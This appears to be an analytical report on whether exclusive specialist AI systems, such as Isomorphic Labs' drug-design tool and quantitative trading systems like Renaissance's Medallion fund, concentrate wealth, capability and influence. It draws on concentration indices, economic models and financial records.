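# Exclusive specialist AI systems and the concentration of wealth and power

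## What exclusive specialist systems are and how concentration is measured

An exclusive specialist AI system does one narrow kind of work better than the best humans, and only its owner and the owner's chosen partners can use it. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a London company that Google DeepMind spun off to design drugs, announced such a system, IsoDDE, but did not disclose its method. According to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the company's 27-page technical report gives other scientists little idea of how to match the results.

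Such systems also exist in trading and chip design. They raise the questions of how much they concentrate money, technical capability and political influence in a few hands, how they do so, and whether general AI would concentrate them more.

### Specialist, general and exclusive

The term *specialist system* here means an AI system that exceeds the best humans at one narrow kind of task and does little else. Before the present boom, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, far above human ability in one field and useless outside it. *AI as IA* (2025) gives the examples of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi. Morris and colleagues proposed a scale in 2024, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), that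 ranks systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. The top row for narrow systems, which outperform every human, includes the chess engine Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks.

*General AI* means an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work, including work it wasn't specifically built to do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats generality as a matter of degree. Near the bottom of its scale, an agent masters a single task, such as one game, but can't apply the skill even to closely related tasks. One level up, an agent masters a family of tasks with a common structure, such as board games in general. In this report, "specialist" covers both levels. IsoDDE probably belongs on the second, since it predicts the shapes of molecules, where they bind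 and how strongly.

The advantage an AI system gives its owner depends on how much better it is than the next best tool a rival can get, and so on who has access. Superhuman ability alone is therefore not enough to concentrate wealth or power. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts AlphaFold as superhuman at its one task, but it also points out that computers have long beaten people at arithmetic. Calculators are so widely available that owning one has made no one powerful. Similarly, anyone can download Stockfish, a superhuman chess engine.

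Such a system is called *exclusive* because only the owner and its chosen partners use it, and the owner publishes neither the model nor the method. In real cases exclusivity, too, is a matter of degree, and an exclusive system can have more than one user. Isomorphic has drug-development deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis. Its president, Max Jaderberg, told *Nature*, in an article reprinted by Scientific American, that the company has built separate versions of IsoDDE for work with partners, with different data in them. *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026) reported that the drug maker MSD became a partner in November 2026, combining its proprietary data with Isomorphic's engine. Several of the world's largest drug companies therefore now have some share in a tool that university laboratories cannot use.

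A model is also used alongside other resources. When Isomorphic Labs raised 5 billion dollars in November 2026, its funding announcement described prediction models, AI agents that reason over biological systems, teams that pair machine-learning researchers with experienced drug hunters, and infrastructure for clinical development (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Economists use the term *complementary assets* for the other things an owner needs to earn money from a tool, such as capital, laboratories, factories, patents and licences. Because the owner's profit also depends on these assets, it is a poor measure of what the AI contributed. A company with excellent laboratories and a mediocre model may well earn more than a company with a better model but worse laboratories.

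### Wealth, capability and influence

The owner of an exclusive specialist system can gain wealth (income and assets), technical capability (the ability to do things its rivals cannot), or influence (the power to change what other people, firms or governments can do or have to pay). Writers on AI and power often conflate these, which causes much confusion because any one of them can grow without the others.

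Isomorphic's technical capability is ahead of its income. At the time of its November 2026 funding round, its drug candidates were still preclinical, meaning no patient had yet taken one in a trial. The 5 billion dollars is what investors will pay for a chance at future medicines. It makes the owners richer on paper and gives them the means to build more, but it isn't evidence that the system has earned anything. AlphaFold has also shown capability, but its protein database is free. More than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the database, according to the company's February announcement. Isomorphic Labs helped develop the later AlphaFold 3.

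Wealth can also grow without much influence. A trading firm that forecasts prices well may have no customers who depend on it, and so nobody it can threaten to cut off. Its owners become influential only if they use the money.

Specialist software can give its owner influence without superhuman performance. In May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged a $35 billion merger of two makers of engineering software. The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Synopsys, Inc. and ANSYS, Inc.* alleged that the merged company would be the only remaining supplier of software for designing optical devices, and could determine what the makers of screens, lenses and mirrors paid for it. Customers had built their models and intellectual property around these tools and could not easily leave. The power came from the difficulty of switching, which a specialist AI system might increase or reduce.

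### How to measure concentration

*Concentration* here means a large and lasting share of income, capability or influence in the hands of few owners. For markets, the simplest measure is the share of the largest firms, usually the top one or the top four. It is easy to read, but it ignores how the leading firms divide the market among themselves. Competition authorities therefore prefer the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the squares:

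HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. The older US merger guidelines, in *Concentration and Market Shares*, justify this on the grounds that large firms play a greater part in competition. The index approaches zero in a market of many small firms and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, so 3,000 corresponds to about 3.3 equal firms.

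| Market shares (per cent) | Largest firm | Four largest firms | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six equal firms | 16.7 | 66.7 | 1,667 |
| Five equal firms | 20 | 80 | 2,000 |
| Four equal firms | 25 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 40 | 100 | 3,000 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 70 | 100 | 5,200 |
| One firm | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

US authorities describe a market with an index between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024). These thresholds are conventions, and the agencies have changed them over time. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* explains that the agencies set them in 1982, raised them in 2010 and returned to the original figures in 2023. The new administration kept them in February 2025, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025). A merger of two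 firms with market shares of a and b percent raises the index by 2ab. In the example above, a merger of the two smallest firms would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points, four times the increase at which the agencies presume harm in a highly concentrated market.

Rough market shares can be enough to show whether a market exceeds the threshold. The FTC put the combined share of Synopsys and Ansys in 2023 at about 100 per cent for optical design software, over 70 per cent for tools that analyse a chip's power use early in its design, and over 60 per cent for software to design light-based components. Two firms with a given combined share add least to the index when they are equal in size. Even on that assumption, the three markets score at least 5,000, 2,450 and 1,800 before any merger, and the smaller suppliers' shares raise the last figure above the threshold. The FTC allowed the merger on condition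 that the two companies sold the overlapping tools to Keysight Technologies.

An exclusive system fits this scheme badly because its owner does not sell it. It has no customers and so no market share, and a secret trading model could be the best in the world without changing any index of the software market. The effects of exclusive systems appear, if at all, in shares of trading volume, new medicines or chips, where they are mixed with the effects of everything else the firm does well. The index also ignores who owns each firm. A company with four partners and a company owned by millions of pension savers can have the same market share but very different effects on the distribution of wealth.

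Measured concentration also depends on the period covered. Suppose that ten firms take turns, each holding an entire market for one year. The index is 10,000 in every year. But if sales are the same each year, each firm has a tenth of the decade's sales, and the index for the whole decade is 1,000. Much of the disagreement about specialist AI comes down to which of these figures people have in mind. The useful quantity to measure is the *head start*, the time between one owner's first use of a capability and the day rivals match it. A series of short head starts held by different firms is very different from one firm's long head start, but the index at a single moment can be the same for both.

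For wealth, the most direct measure is the *excess return*, which is profit above what the same capital would earn in an ordinary investment of equal risk. If a firm earns 250 million dollars in a year on a billion dollars of capital, and equally risky investments pay 10 per cent, its excess return is 150 million. A higher rate of return can produce a smaller excess return. Again assuming that equally risky investments pay 10 per cent, a trading strategy that makes 60 per cent on 100 million dollars has an excess return of 50 million, while a business that makes 15 per cent on 10 billion has one of 500 million. The trader could close the gap by investing more, unless the strategy has a *capacity limit*, a scale beyond which using it more brings no more profit. Excess return is difficult to calculate because nobody observes "equal risk" directly, and because the calculation must include money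 spent on systems that failed, which the records of surviving systems leave out.

No comparable index exists for capability or influence. To assess capability, researchers compare systems on the same tests and count the months until a rival matches the leader. To assess influence, they look at who depends on a system's owner, what the owner could refuse them, and how the owner spends its money.

### The channels

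Ownership of a system can turn into wealth, capability or influence by five routes, or channels:

- Profit at others' expense: a trader with better forecasts gains what the people on the other side of the trade lose.
- A head start in products: the owner brings a medicine or a chip to market, or patents it, before rivals can.
- A data loop: use of the tool produces data that improve the tool, which then gathers more data.
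- Refusal of access: the owner, or its government, denies the system to rivals or to whole countries.
- Conversion: the owner spends the money on political influence or on other AI.

They differ in what they do for everyone else. Trading profits of this kind mostly move money from one party to another, whereas a new medicine helps patients even while its owner charges a high price. The data loop is the one that could make a lead last. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the advantages of data and computing power as self-reinforcing and expects them to eliminate competition over time. This is a strong claim about AI in general, but one can test it on specialist systems. If it holds for them, the leaders' shares should keep rising and rivals should take longer and longer to catch up.

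### Why the question matters

Some authors argue for building specialist tools instead of general AI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre does so mainly on safety grounds in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, and concedes that concentration of power would remain a concern. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*. They expect specialist models to be so small and cheap to train that universities, professional associations and individual firms could make their own, and that the economic gains would spread. But their argument depends on access, because cheap training does little for outsiders when the owner keeps the method secret and holds data that no one else can obtain.

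*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an extreme form of the fear about general AI, in which the first actor to develop sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. It is much less clear whether a tool that only designs drugs or only trades shares could give anyone that kind of power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated access can give a few organisations disproportionate authority, but that anyone who predicts catastrophe from it must still explain how that influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. This caution applies to both general and specialist AI.

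### Kinds of evidence

Economic models show who keeps the gains from an exclusive tool under stated assumptions, such as how many rivals have a similar one, but not whether a particular firm meets those assumptions. Company accounts and court filings give actual profits, but only for the firm as a whole, and private firms disclose little unless a lawsuit or a bond issue forces them to. Records of individual trades are much more detailed, and researchers can use them to measure who gained from whom down to fractions of a *basis point* (a hundredth of one per cent). These records show the speed and result of a trade, but seldom the software behind it.

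Political and investment disclosures trace money from an owner to a campaign or an AI company, but it is harder to tell what the money bought. Comparisons of closed and open systems can show when the open ones caught up, but only if both have been run on the same test, and the owner of a closed system decides which results to release.

Evidence about cause and effect comes mainly from *natural experiments*, real events that changed conditions for some and not for others, which lets researchers compare the two groups. The relevant ones concern access to scientific data, and applying their results to AI models requires further argument. Statistics across industries cover thousands of firms and can show whether those that invest more in software and AI later gain market share. But they usually combine exclusive systems with software that anyone can buy, and large firms may invest more simply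 because they are large. There is the least to measure when comparing specialist systems with general AI, and most work on that comparison consists of arguments and forecasts.

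## Economic models of who keeps the gains from an exclusive tool

Four quantities decide what an exclusive tool is worth to its owner: how much it adds per unit of use, how many units the owner can use it on, what share of the addition the owner keeps, and how long rivals take to match it. Together they give the tool's value today:

V = g × C × k × [1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + … + 1/(1 + r)ᵀ]

Here g is the yearly gain per unit beyond what the next best tool would give. A unit can be a dollar invested, a drug programme or a chip. C is the capacity, k is the share kept, and T is the head start in years. The discount rate, r, reflects that a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now.

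Suppose a trading tool adds 40 cents a year to each dollar invested, on up to 10 billion dollars, and its owner keeps the whole gain of 4 billion dollars a year. If rivals need 30 years to match it, the tool is worth about 61 billion dollars to its owner today at a 5 per cent discount rate. Now suppose a chip-design tool saves 1,000 dollars on each of 100 million chips a year, and its owner keeps a fifth of the saving, or 20 billion dollars. If rivals match it after one year, it is worth about 19 billion dollars to its owner at the same discount rate. The chip tool produces 25 times the yearly gain but is worth less than a third as much to its owner.

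| Head start | Value today of 4 billion a year | Value today of 20 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.8 billion | 19.0 billion |
| 3 years | 10.9 billion | 54.5 billion |
| 4 years | 14.2 billion | 70.9 billion |
| 10 years | 30.9 billion | 154.4 billion |
| 30 years | 61.5 billion | 307.4 billion |

Doubling the gain, the capacity or the share kept doubles a tool's value, but extending the trading tool's head start from 30 years to 60 adds only 14 billion, because discounting shrinks distant profits. The owner also can't know in advance how long the head start will last. If rivals have a 10 per cent chance each year of catching up before that year's profit arrives, a profit of 4 billion a year with no fixed end is worth only 24 billion.

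The formula leaves out the cost of building the tool and of the failed attempts before it. It also treats the four terms as independent, which they rarely are. For example, an owner who uses the tool more widely shows rivals that such a tool can be built, and needs more staff, who may leave and take the method with them.

### Gain and price: large and small inventions

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow worked out what an inventor earns from a method that cuts an industry's costs. Everyone in the industry can still use the old method, so the inventor can't charge customers more than what production cost under that method.

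In a simple example, a good costs 60 dollars to make and sells for 60 under competition, and buyers take 100 units minus one for each dollar of the price. An invention lowers the cost to 40. The inventor would earn most by charging 70 as a monopolist, but the old producers would win the customers back at that price. The inventor therefore charges 60 (or slightly less), sells 40 units and earns 20 on each, 800 in all, while buyers gain nothing. If the invention instead lowers the cost to 10, the ideal monopoly price is 55, which is below the old producers' cost. The inventor earns 45 on each of 45 units, 2,025 in all, and buyers save 5 dollars a unit. Economists call an invention *drastic* when it lowers the cost so much that competition from the old technology no longer limits the monopolist's price.

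A specialist tool that is better than its rivals, but not overwhelmingly, is like the smaller invention. Its owner can keep the whole cost saving until the head start ends, and customers have to wait until then for a share.

Arrow also found that a monopolist has less reason to invent than an outsider, which should favor newcomers. In the example, a monopolist with a cost of 60 charges 80 and earns 400. Lowering its cost to 40 would raise its profit to 900, a gain of 500, while an outsider with the same invention would gain 800. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that the comparison changes if the outsider will get the invention unless the monopolist does. The monopolist would then lose the whole market, so it would pay up to 900 to keep the tool for itself, while the outsider would pay at most 800. Which case applies to an AI tool depends on whether the incumbent can anticipate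 the newcomer and buy it.

Selling a secret method is hard because a buyer can't judge its worth before seeing it and has no need to pay afterward. This gives owners a reason to use their tools themselves. An AI owner can partly avoid the problem by selling predictions and keeping the model. In Arrow's calculation, though, the inventor collects a royalty from the entire industry. An owner who neither licenses the method nor sells its predictions has to make all 40 units itself, which requires factories.

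### Gain and capacity in trading

Because trading profits come mostly from other traders, the gain from a better forecast depends on how many people trade without it.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why informed traders must earn something. In their model some traders pay a cost c to learn about a share's true value, and others look only at its price. Random buying and selling keeps the price from revealing everything. As more traders pay, the price reflects more of what they know, and knowing it is worth less. Traders stop buying information when

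c = (1/2a) × ln(Vᵤ / Vᵢ)

where a is their aversion to risk, Vᵤ is the variance of the share's payoff for someone who sees only the price, and Vᵢ is the smaller variance for someone informed. If the price revealed everything, the two variances would be equal and the right-hand side would be zero. Nobody would then pay for research, and the price would have nothing to reveal.

In this model informed traders only cover their costs, because anyone can buy the same information at the same cost. An exclusive system breaks that assumption. Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) covers the case of a single informed trader, who knows that large orders will move the price and therefore trades less than the forecast alone would justify. In the simplest version the trader's expected profit is

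½ × σᵥ × σᵤ

where σᵥ is the uncertainty about the asset's value that the trader has resolved, and σᵤ is the typical size of everyone else's uninformed orders. Even a perfect forecast earns little in a market where few others trade, and once the forecast is perfect, more intelligence adds nothing. Exclusivity matters a great deal here. One rival with the same forecast cuts the owner's profit by 53 per cent, since the two must share the gains and also compete them down. Kyle's trader does get the forecast for nothing, so a real owner has to subtract what the system cost.

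In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004), Jonathan Berk and Richard Green assumed that a fund manager has limited capacity, with returns shrinking as the fund grows because larger trades move prices more and good ideas run out. Suppose a manager's average excess return starts at 20 cents on the dollar and falls by 1 cent for every billion dollars under management. The total excess return on a fund of q billion dollars is then 0.20q − 0.01q² billion dollars. It peaks at 1 billion dollars when the fund holds 10 billion and falls to zero at 20 billion.

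Investors who recognise the manager's skill keep adding money until their return falls to what they could earn elsewhere. With a fee of 10 per cent, they stop at 10 billion, and the manager takes the entire gain of 1 billion. A manager who starts at 40 cents instead of 20 runs 20 billion and earns 4 billion. Doubling the skill quadruples the profit, so an owner whose tool is modestly more accurate than its rivals can earn far more than they do.

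The usual example of a capacity limit is Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, which pays out its profits instead of keeping them in the fund. Ľuboš Pástor, Robert Stambaugh and Lucian Taylor found in 2015 that the returns of US share funds clearly fell as the industry grew, but they found weaker evidence that an individual fund's own size reduced its returns. If that holds for trading systems, rivals can use up an owner's capacity without ever finding its method.

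### The share that owners keep

William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured, on average, only about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations, with the rest going mainly to consumers through lower prices. In his model, an innovation lowers costs, the firm keeps part of the saving as extra profit, and competition gradually reduces that part. Comparing productivity with profits in the US non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2001, he estimated that firms initially kept around 7 per cent of the saving, and judged that this share shrank by about 20 per cent a year.

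On these figures, the owner of the chip tool earns 7 billion dollars in the first year, 5.6 billion in the next, and so on. At a 5 per cent discount rate, these earnings are worth 28 billion dollars in total. A permanent saving of 100 billion a year is worth 2,000 billion to society, so the owner keeps 1.4 per cent of that value. At a discount rate of about 9 per cent, the share rises to Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent.

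The 2.2 per cent figure is an average over all measured productivity growth, including growth from university science, management ideas and techniques that nobody owned. Owners choose to keep a tool secret when they expect to keep a larger share of the gains than average, so the figure is probably too low for exclusive systems. It doesn't apply to trading, where the benefit to society may be close to nothing and the owner's profit can exceed it.

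David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) explains why some innovators keep a much larger share of the gains than others by looking at how easily rivals can copy an invention and who owns the complementary assets needed to sell it. For example, the British company EMI brought the CT scanner to the US market in 1973. Hospitals needed training, support and servicing, which established medical equipment makers were better placed to provide, and patents did not keep those companies out. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight.

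Whoever owns the scarce asset can keep most of the gains, whether that asset is the tool or the ability to use it. Suppose a drug-design tool adds 10 billion dollars to the value of a research programme, and five equally good companies can run the clinical trials. The tool's owner can make the companies compete and keep nearly all of the 10 billion. If there are instead three such tools, each as accurate as the first, and only one company can run the trials, that company gets nearly all of it.

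Teece's account rests on case histories and does not provide a way to predict how the gains will be split. It also treats ownership of the complementary assets as fixed, although a tool's owner with enough money can buy or build them. Isomorphic Labs' $5 billion funding round, part of which is for clinical development, can be read as an attempt to do so before the company's head start runs out.

### Data loops and the length of the lead

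The models so far assume that the head start lasts a fixed number of years. In models by the economists Maryam Farboodi, Laura Veldkamp and their co-authors, data can extend it. Firms collect data as they do business, and they use it to make better predictions. This makes them more productive, so they do more business and collect more data.

In Farboodi and Veldkamp's *A Model of the Data Economy* (2021), each firm uses data to predict the best way to produce, which keeps changing. When a firm has little data, it can have increasing returns, because the data it gains by growing makes further growth easier. A firm that starts with too little data may stay stuck. Returns later diminish because prediction errors can only shrink towards a minimum.

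A simplified version shows how fast this happens. In it, the quantity a firm wants to predict drifts each year by a random amount with a variance of 1, and a year's data is measured by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. A firm that gathers 1 unit of precision a year eventually predicts next year's value with an error variance of 1.62. The error variance is 1.09 with 10 units a year and 1.01 with 100, so the first tenfold increase in data cuts it by a third and the second by about 7 per cent. No amount of data gets it below 1, because the firm gathers all its data before the next drift.

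The loop stops when the data from one more unit of business add less to profit than that unit costs, or when old data go out of date as fast as new data come in. A leader at that point can stay ahead, but its lead no longer grows. The loop alone is therefore not enough to support the prediction that data advantages will eventually eliminate competition.

The way a market rewards accuracy could keep profits flowing to the leader long after extra data have almost stopped improving its forecasts. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, firms gain in proportion to how much their errors shrink. In an auction, however, the bidder with a slightly better estimate can win most of the contests worth winning.

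In *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (2019), Farboodi, Veldkamp, Roxana Mihet and Thomas Philippon found that data make the largest firms larger, but that a small firm that uses data well can overtake a traditional incumbent. The small firm must first survive a period of losses, so whether the leader's head start lasts depends partly on the small firm's access to finance.

### Bottlenecks and the size of the gain

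How much can a tool add to a whole economy? That depends on everything else production needs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a set of tasks that are all necessary. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Total output is

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i and αᵢ its importance. When σ is below 1 the inner exponent is negative. As the output of one task grows towards infinity, its term in the sum therefore shrinks to zero. The task no longer holds the others back, but it can't replace them.

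If tasks that make up a share s of all costs become free and unlimited, and the output of the other tasks stays as it was, total output rises by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2 per cent richer. Automating 90 per cent of the economy would raise output tenfold.

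The estimated gain depends heavily on the assumption that other inputs stay fixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) applies the same idea to research, but lets a laboratory move its budget. When machines do a third of the work for free, the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks, which multiplies progress by 1/(1 − s) a second time. At the same elasticity, automating a third of the costs speeds up research by a factor of 2.25, compared with 1.5 under the fixed-input formula.

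| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.3, other inputs fixed | σ = 0.5, other inputs fixed | σ = 0.5, budget moves to remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 50 per cent | 1.35 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 90 per cent | 2.68 | 10.00 | 100.00 |

The gains from narrow tools add up slowly at first. At σ = 0.5 with other inputs fixed, five tools that each automate a different 2 per cent of the economy raise output by 11 per cent. When 90 per cent is already automated, automating another 2 per cent raises output from 10 to 12.5 times its original level. Breadth is therefore the main advantage of general AI in these models, but most of the gain comes only after most of the economy has been automated.

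The same holds inside a laboratory. Benjamin Jones considers an AI that becomes infinitely good at half of the work that machines already do, where machines and materials take a third of the budget. Research would speed up by 44 per cent. The AI's owner could do in ten years what would take a rival without it a little over fourteen, before allowing for discoveries getting harder to make. To speed up research tenfold, AI would have to take over about half of what human researchers now do, however good it was at other tasks. A very capable AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, but the effect could be modest in drug development, which requires many experiments.

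We can't infer from this who gets the money. Jones and Tonetti assume perfect competition, so when a task becomes abundant, its price falls and its suppliers earn less. They point to computers, whose share of US business income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even as computing power grew rapidly. In the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) said that the high returns go to whatever is still scarce. This extends Teece's point about complementary assets to a whole economy.

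An exclusive owner, however, has no reason to make its output free. When σ is below 1, buyers cut their purchases by proportionally less than the price rises, so the owner earns more by raising the price until the old method can compete again, as with Arrow's smaller invention. In a $30 trillion economy, tasks that account for 2 per cent of output cost $600 billion a year. An owner who could do them for almost nothing, and charged just under the old price, would collect nearly all of that. A gain that barely shows in national statistics could therefore make one company the most profitable in the world. Even a tenfold gain could leave no owner especially rich if competition spread it widely enough.

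These calculations are all sensitive to σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their baseline, based on estimates of how easily businesses swap machines for workers. Making a third of the economy free raises output by 19 per cent if σ is 0.3, but more than triples output if σ is 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives the same 19 per cent for replacing half of all inputs, which would require a σ of only 0.2. The blog may have meant half of labour, which is a third of the economy.

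The estimates of σ also come from small historical changes. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* objects to using them for something like a thousandfold increase in remote workers, because the elasticity may fall as the change gets bigger and new bottlenecks appear. The elasticity could instead be higher than estimated if people find methods of production that don't need the scarce tasks.

Forecasts built on the model are even less certain. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti put output 19 per cent above its previous trend by 2060 if AI continues past patterns of automation. The March 2026 version puts it 13 per cent above, and Charles Jones's slides from May put it 15 per cent above. In their fastest scenario, forecast growth in 2040 rose from just under 10 per cent a year in March to 13 per cent in May. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30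 per cent by then, expecting automation to come sooner. The forecasts are uncertain partly because past automation is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Bottlenecks affect influence as well as income. When every task is essential, losing one can cost far more than its share of spending. Charles Jones, in the working paper that shares the talk's title, warns that weak links can therefore delay AI's benefits and speed up its harms, for example if someone uses a superhuman programming system to hack the financial system. An owner who only refuses access to a tool has less power than such a hacker, as long as customers can go back to the old method. The threat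 to refuse access becomes stronger once customers have closed the old factories or let go of the people who knew how to run them.

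## Financial records of quantitative trading firms

Quantitative trading firms use software to predict small price movements, trade on those predictions very often, and borrow money to increase their gains. They have used secret tools for decades, and they can profit from a better prediction without first running a clinical trial or building a factory. If exclusive specialist systems make any owners rich, they should make the owners of these firms rich. The firms fit the definition well but not perfectly. Their software can reprice thousands of securities within milliseconds, which no person could do, but outsiders don't know how much of it is AI and how much is simpler statistics.

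### Small edges, many trades and borrowed money

Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, reportedly told a friend that the firm's Medallion fund was right on 50.75 per cent of its millions of trades. Whyte (2020), in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches ... Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*, compares this to how a casino makes money.

Suppose each trade wins or loses one dollar. At 50.75 per cent accuracy, the average gain is 1.5 cents a trade. Over 100 trades, the trader expects to gain 1.50 dollars, but luck typically moves the result by 10 dollars either way, and the trader loses money about 40 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 trades, the expected gain is 150 dollars, luck typically moves the result by 100, and the chance of a loss is about 7 per cent. Over a million trades, the expected gain is 15,000 dollars and luck typically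 moves the result by only 1,000, so a loss is practically impossible. Real trading is riskier because many trades can lose money at the same time.

The usual measure of how steady a trader's gains are is the *Sharpe ratio*:

S = (R − R_f) / σ

R is the average yearly return, R_f is the return on safe government bills, and σ is the standard deviation of the yearly return, which measures how much it varies. In the example, making 100 times as many trades multiplies the ratio of average gain to random variation by ten. A tool that is barely better than a coin toss can therefore produce very steady profits if its owner can use it often enough.

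Borrowing then makes the steady profits large. Suppose a firm with 1 billion dollars of its own borrows another 4 billion at 4 per cent. If its 5 billion of positions gain 8 per cent, it makes 400 million, pays 160 million in interest and earns 24 per cent on its own money. If the positions lose 8 per cent, it loses 56 per cent of its own money. If the firm can borrow at the safe rate, borrowing increases its return above that rate and the variation in its returns by the same proportion, so its Sharpe ratio stays the same.

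Gregory Zuckerman, who wrote a book about Renaissance, told Whyte that ample and cheap borrowing was an overlooked reason for Medallion's returns, and that the firm got it through consistent results. Because lenders prefer borrowers with steady results, a firm with better forecasts than its rivals can also borrow more to trade on them.

### The Medallion fund

The Medallion fund, which began trading in 1988, has the longest record. Bradford Cornell of the University of California, Los Angeles, analysed its returns in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (2019), using figures from Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market*. From 1988 to 2018 the fund returned an average of 66.1 per cent a year before fees and 39.2 per cent after them, according to LeCompte's summary of the paper in *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* Before fees, it never had a losing year. After its first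 two years, its worst result was a gain of 31.5 per cent, and it gained 74.6 per cent during the financial crisis.

The same summary gives standard deviations of 31.7 per cent before fees and 20.3 per cent after. If government bills paid about 3 per cent on average, Medallion's Sharpe ratio was about 2.0 before fees and 1.8 after, compared with roughly 0.5 for the US share market. Medallion's ratios understate how safe the fund was, because unusually good years raise the standard deviation just as bad ones do.

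Medallion's lack of a losing year is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because thousands of funds exist and the failed ones drop out of sight. A fund with no skill and an even chance of a profit each year would have 31 profitable years in a row about once in 2 billion tries. With a 75 per cent chance, which is closer to the odds for ordinary shares, it would do so about once in 7,500 tries. The size of Medallion's gains is much harder to attribute to luck. Cornell calculated that 100 dollars in Medallion would have grown to 398.7 million dollars before fees. An investor who knew each month whether shares would beat government bills, and always held the better of the two, would have turned the same 100 dollars into 331,288 dollars.

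But Medallion's success is weak evidence of what a typical firm earns from such tools. Whyte writes that the fund's success doubtless inspired other quantitative funds that tried and failed to copy its returns.

Very few people received Medallion's profits. Renaissance closed the fund to new outside money in 1993 and had cashed out its remaining outside investors by 2006. *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (Rekenthaler, 2017) reports fees of 5 per cent of the fund's assets plus 44 per cent of the remaining profit, far above the 2 and 20 per cent that hedge funds usually charge. Since the only investors left work at Renaissance, the fees move money from the staff who hold the fund to the owners of the firm. The return before fees is therefore a better measure of what the system earned than the return after fees, which shows only what the fund's investors received.

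### Why the fund stayed small

Medallion must have a capacity limit. One billion dollars growing at 39 per cent a year for 31 years would become about 27 trillion dollars. The true figure would be nearer 20 trillion, because a return that varies from year to year compounds more slowly than its average suggests. Either sum is implausible for a single fund, since all US shares together were worth roughly 30 trillion dollars at the end of 2018.

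Renaissance evidently knows that a fund can become less profitable as it grows. Whyte reports that its fund returned more than 29 per cent after fees every year from 2010 to 2018 but stayed at about 10 billion dollars because the firm paid out the profits. Rekenthaler gives a size of only 3.5 billion, so the exact figure is uncertain. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University who advised Cornell on the paper, told Whyte that many funds with a good idea take in more money and become less profitable, as Berk and Green's model predicts.

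The cap greatly limits how much wealth the fund can concentrate. A 10-billion-dollar fund that earns 39 per cent a year and pays it all out produces 3.9 billion a year, or about 120 billion over 31 years. The owners' gains from the fund stay roughly constant each year instead of compounding, and they have to invest their payouts somewhere less profitable. Zuckerman's book puts Medallion's actual trading profits through 2018 at a little over 100 billion dollars. This made a few people extremely rich, but it was less than half of one per cent of the 27 trillion that unlimited compounding would have given them.

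Renaissance also runs two larger funds that are open to outside investors, the Institutional Equities Fund and Institutional Diversified Alpha. In 2018 they gained 8.5 and 3.2 per cent, while Medallion gained 76 per cent (probably before fees). The gap was smaller in 2016, when they gained 21.5 and 10.7 per cent after fees and Medallion gained 25 per cent. The two funds follow different strategies from Medallion's, which suggests that Renaissance's management alone was not enough to extend Medallion's advantage to larger investments.

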